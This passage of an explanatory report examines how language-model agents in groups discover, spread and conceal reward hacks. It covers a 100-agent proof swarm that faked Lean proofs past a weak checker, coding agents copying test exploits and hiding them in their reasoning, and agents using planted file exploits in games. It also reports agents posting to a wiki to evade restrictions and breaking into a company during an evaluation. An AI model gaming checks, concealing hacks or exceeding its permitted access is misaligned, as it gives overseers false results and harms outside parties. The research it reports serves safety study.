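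If both players know what the lamp means, they earn 10. If they have no agreed meaning, guessing earns nothing on average, so Alice should remove the wall, which guarantees 5. The models were told that they would play with unfamiliar partners, but pairs of different models scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro treated "cat" as the natural meaning of a lit lamp, while GPT-5.2 chose "dog".

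More capable models did not reliably do better. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall, while several larger ones turned on the light whichever animal they saw. Among newer models, more reasoning led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

Even a familiar partner did not always help. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, the model removed the wall in about 5 percent of cases instead of 75 percent. In the rest, it turned on the light for both animals, a signal from which Bob could learn nothing. Unlike agents trained together, the two copies had no chance to agree on a code beforehand.

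Giving all the models the same written principles for coordination led them to choose the safe 5 points consistently. The principles do not define what the light means, so developers would not need to agree on signals for each game. They would, however, all have to adopt the same text.

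## Language-model agents: scores, checkers and strategies that spread between agents

A score can influence a language model in two ways. During training, a reward changes the model's weights, as it did for the football and traffic agents. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the model may read about a score in its instructions and try to raise it. Its behaviour can still change during a run because every message, file and test result it reads becomes part of the input for its next action. No reward function or discount factor operates at that stage, although earlier training may have taught the model to seek high scores.

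Most public evidence on groups of language-model agents comes from models that had finished training. Google DeepMind gave 100 such agents a set of mathematical problems. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (*Hack-Verifiable Environments*, 2026) put other agents in text games with planted flaws. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, 2026) trained a few models with a flawed reward, then let other models read their code and plans. OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other agents.

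| Agents | Does a reward change their weights? | What they pursue |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's proof-writing agents | No | Credit for solved problems |
| Players of the text games | No | Winning |
| Coding agents that start the hacking | Yes, each trained alone | Passing automated tests |
| Coding agents that read their work | No | Solving tasks under the same tests |
| OpenAI's jointly trained models | Yes, alongside other agents | Joint objectives |

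### One hundred agents and a weak checker

DeepMind's paper *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* came out on 3 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*. Kumari (2026), in *Can AI agents police each other?*, reports that 100 agents, all running on the model Gemini 3.1 Pro, had to prove 71 statements in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The agents could post on a public board, message each other privately and read a shared library that automatically stored every accepted proof. The problems ranged from simple exercises to open conjectures, according to Clark (2026) in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 472*.

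The agents' instructions forbade cheating and said that any attempt to bypass verification would earn no credit. But speed mattered, because the first accepted proof closed a problem to everyone else. The checker was also weak, since it examined a submission's text and whether it compiled but did not fully test whether the submission proved the intended statement.

In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems correctly. Then one of them, prover-theta, got stuck and found a way to make a hard statement trivially true that the checker didn't detect. About 27 minutes later, the checker had accepted the group's invalid solutions to the other 34. A results table would have shown 71 out of 71, when the true figure was 37, or 52 percent. The set included open conjectures, so a perfect score should have looked suspicious.

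Prover-theta's accepted submissions went into the library like any others. Agents that read them worked out the trick, saved it in their own notes and passed it on in private messages. Kumari gives the size of four groups:

| Group | Agents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Used the exploit despite the instructions |
| Converts | 5 | Held back at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to use it and objected |
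| Unaware | 62 | Never learned of it |

Of the 100 agents, 38 came across the flaw, and 14 of those (37 percent) cheated. Some agents both cheated and reported the flaw, since Clark mentions two converts that reported it and suggested repairs. Every agent ran on the same model, so the differences in behavior presumably came from what each had read, the mathematical persona DeepMind had given it, and chance. Another 100 copies could split differently.

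### Why the race favoured cheating

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* quotes an agent that saw others' fake proofs accepted and decided the threat of zero credit "now appears to be a bluff". Honest work was slow, and it was also risky because each problem closed after one accepted proof, so another agent could get there first.

Suppose a rival has a 5 percent chance of claiming an open problem in any given minute. A proof that takes t minutes then earns 0.95ᵗ of a credit on average, exactly as if the agent had a discount factor of 0.95 per minute. An honest proof that takes 20 minutes is worth 0.36, and a fake that takes one minute is worth 0.95 if the checker accepts it. If the agent believes the checker will catch the fake with probability q, the fake is worth

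0.95(1 − q),

which is more than 0.36 whenever q is below about 62 percent. Each accepted fake gave the other agents a reason to lower their estimate of q. It also sped up the race. If the chance of losing a problem rises to 10 percent a minute, the honest proof is worth only 0.12.

This reasoning fits the agents that adopted the strategy, but the same calculation applied to the 24 agents that refused. They gave more weight to the instructions, or to the purpose of the task, than to the credit.

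### Objections without power

One whistleblower, prover-beta, found the fakes in the library after losing a hard problem. According to Kumari, it warned other agents in private messages, filed bug reports and stopped working. Another, prover-rho, confirmed the flaw with its own test, declined to exploit it, posted a public warning and left the simulation. Some agents proposed a sound repair, which was to check separately that the finished proof established the intended statement.

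None of this stopped the cheating. The agents couldn't remove a fake, reopen a problem or penalise the agent responsible, and nobody monitored the complaints channel during the run. In Harvest, by contrast, agents with a beam could drive away those that took too many apples.

An agent called prover-phi guessed that the open problems were there to test alignment. The Next Web calls this guess correct, but also says that DeepMind had set out to study collaboration and that nobody had planned to test for cheating. Agents may behave better when they suspect a test, so a smaller share of them could blow the whistle in ordinary work.

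DeepMind's researchers think fixing the checker is not enough, because they expect repairs to lag behind agents looking for the next flaw. They recommend graduated penalties, rules that agents help to make, and open channels that people can monitor. Clark describes an incident outside the experiment that gives some support to the argument for monitored channels. In June 2026, OpenAI agents that had permission to read the web but not to write on it found a way to leave 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, where they pooled answers and shared ways around their restrictions.

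The 100-agent run gives weaker support to the idea that openness protects a group. The exploit spread through the library, and although the library also let agents discover the fakes, agents still cheated successfully on all 34 remaining problems. The Next Web says the behaviour recurred in independent runs, so a fluke is unlikely. To learn which remedy works, researchers would need to test changes one at a time, such as a stronger checker, a way to dispute proofs, or credit that arrives only after an audit. Delaying credit would also remove much of the advantage of faking a proof quickly.

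### Passing a hack from one agent to another

Prover-theta discovered its exploit during the run, but Hu and colleagues, at Meta and Duke University, deliberately produced hacking agents and measured how often other agents copied them. They first trained four small open-weight models on synthetic documents containing facts about the software that would test their programs, to imitate what a model might learn from ordinary technical texts. They then trained the models on 1,461 programming tasks, rewarding them mainly for passing automated tests. The testing software had known weaknesses that let a program pass without solving the task, and all four models learned to exploit them.

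In a separate version, the instructions described the weaknesses directly. Forbidding the models to exploit them delayed and reduced hacking but did not prevent it.

Hu and colleagues counted a submission as a confirmed hack only if it contained one of three known tricks, passed the weak tests and failed a stricter check. This rule reduces false alarms but misses other ways of cheating. For example, the Qwen models sometimes wrote the expected answers directly into their programs, which could pass both the weak tests and the stricter check.

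Two of the trained models served as sources. In the first test, a target model was given several passing programs that a source had written for other tasks, and then wrote its own. In the second, the target could also revise its program after failing. In the third, the source wrote plans for the target to carry out. The table gives hack rates, in percent, when the source was a trained version of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. In the first two tests, these rates are for targets given ten example programs.

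| Target model | First attempt | Revisions after a failed attempt | Following the source's plans, with revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9 | 17.9 | 10.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5 | 80.6 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9 | 8.7 | 24.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4 | 44.4 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8 | 19.2 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | 24.9 | Not tested |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0 | 1.3 | 40.9 |

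The middle column covers only tasks on which the target failed at first, so a target that hacked most tasks on its first attempt has few cases there. But some contrasts are too large for this to explain. GPT-5.5 almost never copied a hack on its first attempt, but hacked in a quarter of the cases where it had failed and could try again. Llama-3.3-70B never copied a hack from code on its first attempt, but carried out hacking plans on 41 percent of problems. It may not have recognised the trick until a plan explained it, so its apparent good behaviour may have come from a lack of ability, as in the traffic experiments.

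With a clean planner, hacks appeared on at most 1 percent of problems for any target. Sources that had received only the documents or only the reward training also spread almost no hacks in the first test, so the combination of the two mattered.

### When copying grows and when it dies out

Hu and colleagues also removed the original source after one step and let clean agents learn from each other's programs. Their theory explains why the hack sometimes survived. Let x be the share of hacks among the passing programs in circulation. If x is small, an agent that sees k of them meets one hack with a probability of about kx. Let θ be the probability that it then hacks too, and u the probability that it passes without hacking when it has seen no hack. Each attempt adds about kxθ hacks and u other programs to the pool, so the share of hacks at the next step is about

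x′ ≈ (kθ/u) × x.

The share grows if kθ/u is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, the factor is 0.625 on easy tasks (u = 0.8), so a share of 2 percent falls to 0.5 percent in three steps. On hard tasks (u = 0.3), the factor is 1.67, and the same 2 percent share rises to about 9 percent in three steps.

The experimental results broadly agree. Across the full set of tasks, genuine programs usually diluted the hacks. On hard tasks, hacking persisted in several chains and increased among copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose comments justifying the trick also became more frequent and more persuasive. After six steps, these programs spread hacking far more effectively than the original ones. With five examples, Qwen3-235B hacked in 83 percent of the cases where it had first failed, compared with 16 percent when the examples came from the original source. The comments may not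 account for the whole increase, because Gemini 3.1 Pro is also much better at programming than the original source.

DeepMind's agents faced similar conditions. The problems left after the first hour were hard, so few genuine proofs entered the library to reduce the share of fake ones. The formula does not apply exactly, because each problem could have only one accepted proof and agents deliberately looked for useful techniques.

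### Effects on the rest of the team

An agent can respond to a hack's false score without copying the hack. Hu and colleagues had a managing agent assign each task to one of four coders based on their past submissions and test results. Several managing models chose the hacking coder more often than a clean version of the same model. In another setup, one agent combined four coders' programs into a final program. Hacks almost disappeared from the final program if any clean coder had passed the tests, but survived more often if none had.

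Every model hacked less when it had to review its own code, though most still hacked sometimes. A separate reviewing agent blocked most hacks, but most reviewers let more through when they could see that a program had passed the weak tests. The strictest reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions, so a low hack rate alone does not show that a reviewer is useful.

These counts rely on fixed checks, but Hu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether the trained agents' written reasoning admitted the hack. It judged that the Llama and Gemma agents hid or disguised nearly all of their hacks, and the two Qwen agents about 30 percent. Hu and colleagues compared its labels with those of people and other models, which reduces the risk that one judge's quirks produced the result.

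### Planted flaws in text games

Roth and colleagues planted the flaws themselves, so a program could record every use and they didn't need a judge. They took 21 games from TextArena, a collection of text games for language models, and gave players a simulated file system containing something they could exploit. Twelve models played each game in five series of three, and a series counted as hacked if the model used a flaw at least once.

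| Planted flaw | Players | Average hack rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden file with the solution | One | 12.7% | Grok 4.1 Fast, 56.3% |
| A bug in the game's rules | One | 34.8% | Qwen3.6 Plus, 50% |
| A file with the opponent's instructions | Two | 17.5% | GLM-5.1, 60% |
| A file that adds text to what the opponent reads | Two | 3.8% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 31.4% |

Models exploited the two-player flaws less often on average than the single-player ones, but the two sets also contained different kinds of flaws, so the presence of an opponent may not be the reason. Rates also varied widely between models. Without Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average in the last row falls to 1.3 percent. GPT-5.4 mini never exploited a two-player flaw but exploited the single-player flaws in 40 percent of series.

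In a separate test with five models and three two-player games, Roth and colleagues told the player that its opponent was very weak, very capable or cutting-edge. This made little difference for most models. Only one player had access to the files, so the opponent could not learn the hack or retaliate in kind. These games measure whether a model will take unfair advantage of another agent, which is a narrower question than how hacking develops in a group.

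Some single-player results resemble DeepMind's run. Models generally hacked more as puzzles became harder, and an explicit ban reduced hacking but did not end it. When three models played ten games of Wordle in a row with memory of earlier games, a model that had hacked once almost always hacked again. Prover-theta also saved its exploit for future use.

The main weakness is that a model may open a file for innocent reasons. The instructions for the main comparison required models to follow the game's rules but did not specify which files they could read. Roth and colleagues point to written reasoning in which models acknowledge the rules before breaking them, but accept that some flagged actions may reflect curiosity or, in the cases involving bugs, a misunderstanding.

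### Training models in groups

Much less is public about models that learn from rewards while working with other agents. In 2026 interviews reported by the newsletter Understanding AI, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that the company now sometimes trains its models in environments with other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to achieve objectives together. He called this "a very difficult thing to train". Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work.

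These statements don't specify what reward each agent receives, which could make a large difference. If a whole team shares one reward, an agent gains by telling its teammates about an exploit, though it may also learn to leave the work to them. If only the first agent to solve a problem earns a reward, an agent gains by keeping the exploit secret. The agents in DeepMind's experiment couldn't choose whether to share, because the library published every accepted proof.

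Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, claims that OpenAI's training reinforced cooperation in finding exploits. According to Rogero, models exchanged messages through an internal software system for more than two months, and OpenAI continued training after it discovered and patched the problem. The claim about reinforcement is plausible, but confirming it would require knowing how OpenAI calculated the scores and whether the cooperation raised them.

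In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an evaluation organisation, concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the evaluation's scorer worked. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says agents reasoned that they should continue the attack because others had already begun it, but adds that it is not yet clear how strongly this reasoning spread between agents.

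A group's score can also be a poor measure of how well its members cooperate. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents to solve a famous mathematical problem in 2026, but Brown gave less than 10 percent of the credit to the multi-agent approach and most of it to the underlying model. The time limit also affected the comparison between group sizes in tests by Anthropic, where 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30 within two hours, but the smaller groups caught up when they had longer.

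### Discounting over many turns

Language models are usually trained with a discount factor of γ = 1, and this choice matters more when a task takes many turns, in each of which the model acts and reads the result. *GEM* (2025) provides environments for training a single model on such tasks, some with more than 100 turns, and includes case studies of γ. According to the paper, GRPO, a widely used training method, does not fully support a separate reward for each turn or an arbitrary γ. *GEM* uses a version of an older method, REINFORCE, that supports both.

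If the only reward is 1 for completing the task, and the discount factor γ applies once per turn, then at γ = 1 a model that finds a hidden number by trying every possibility earns as much as one that halves the range with each guess, provided both finish. At γ = 0.9, finishing on turn 5 earns 0.66 and finishing on turn 10 earns 0.39, so the faster method earns more, but a task that needs 100 turns earns almost no reward. Unlike discounting per token, discounting per turn does not reduce the reward for a long answer within a single turn.

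*GEM*'s single-agent setting does not account for the turns an agent spends consulting others. Suppose a model working alone has a 60 percent chance of finishing a task on turn 5. If it spends two turns asking a teammate for help, it has a 70 percent chance of finishing on turn 7. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, asking raises its expected return from 0.58 to 0.66. At γ = 0.9, asking lowers it from 0.39 to 0.37, so training would discourage the model from asking, even though asking would help the team complete more tasks.
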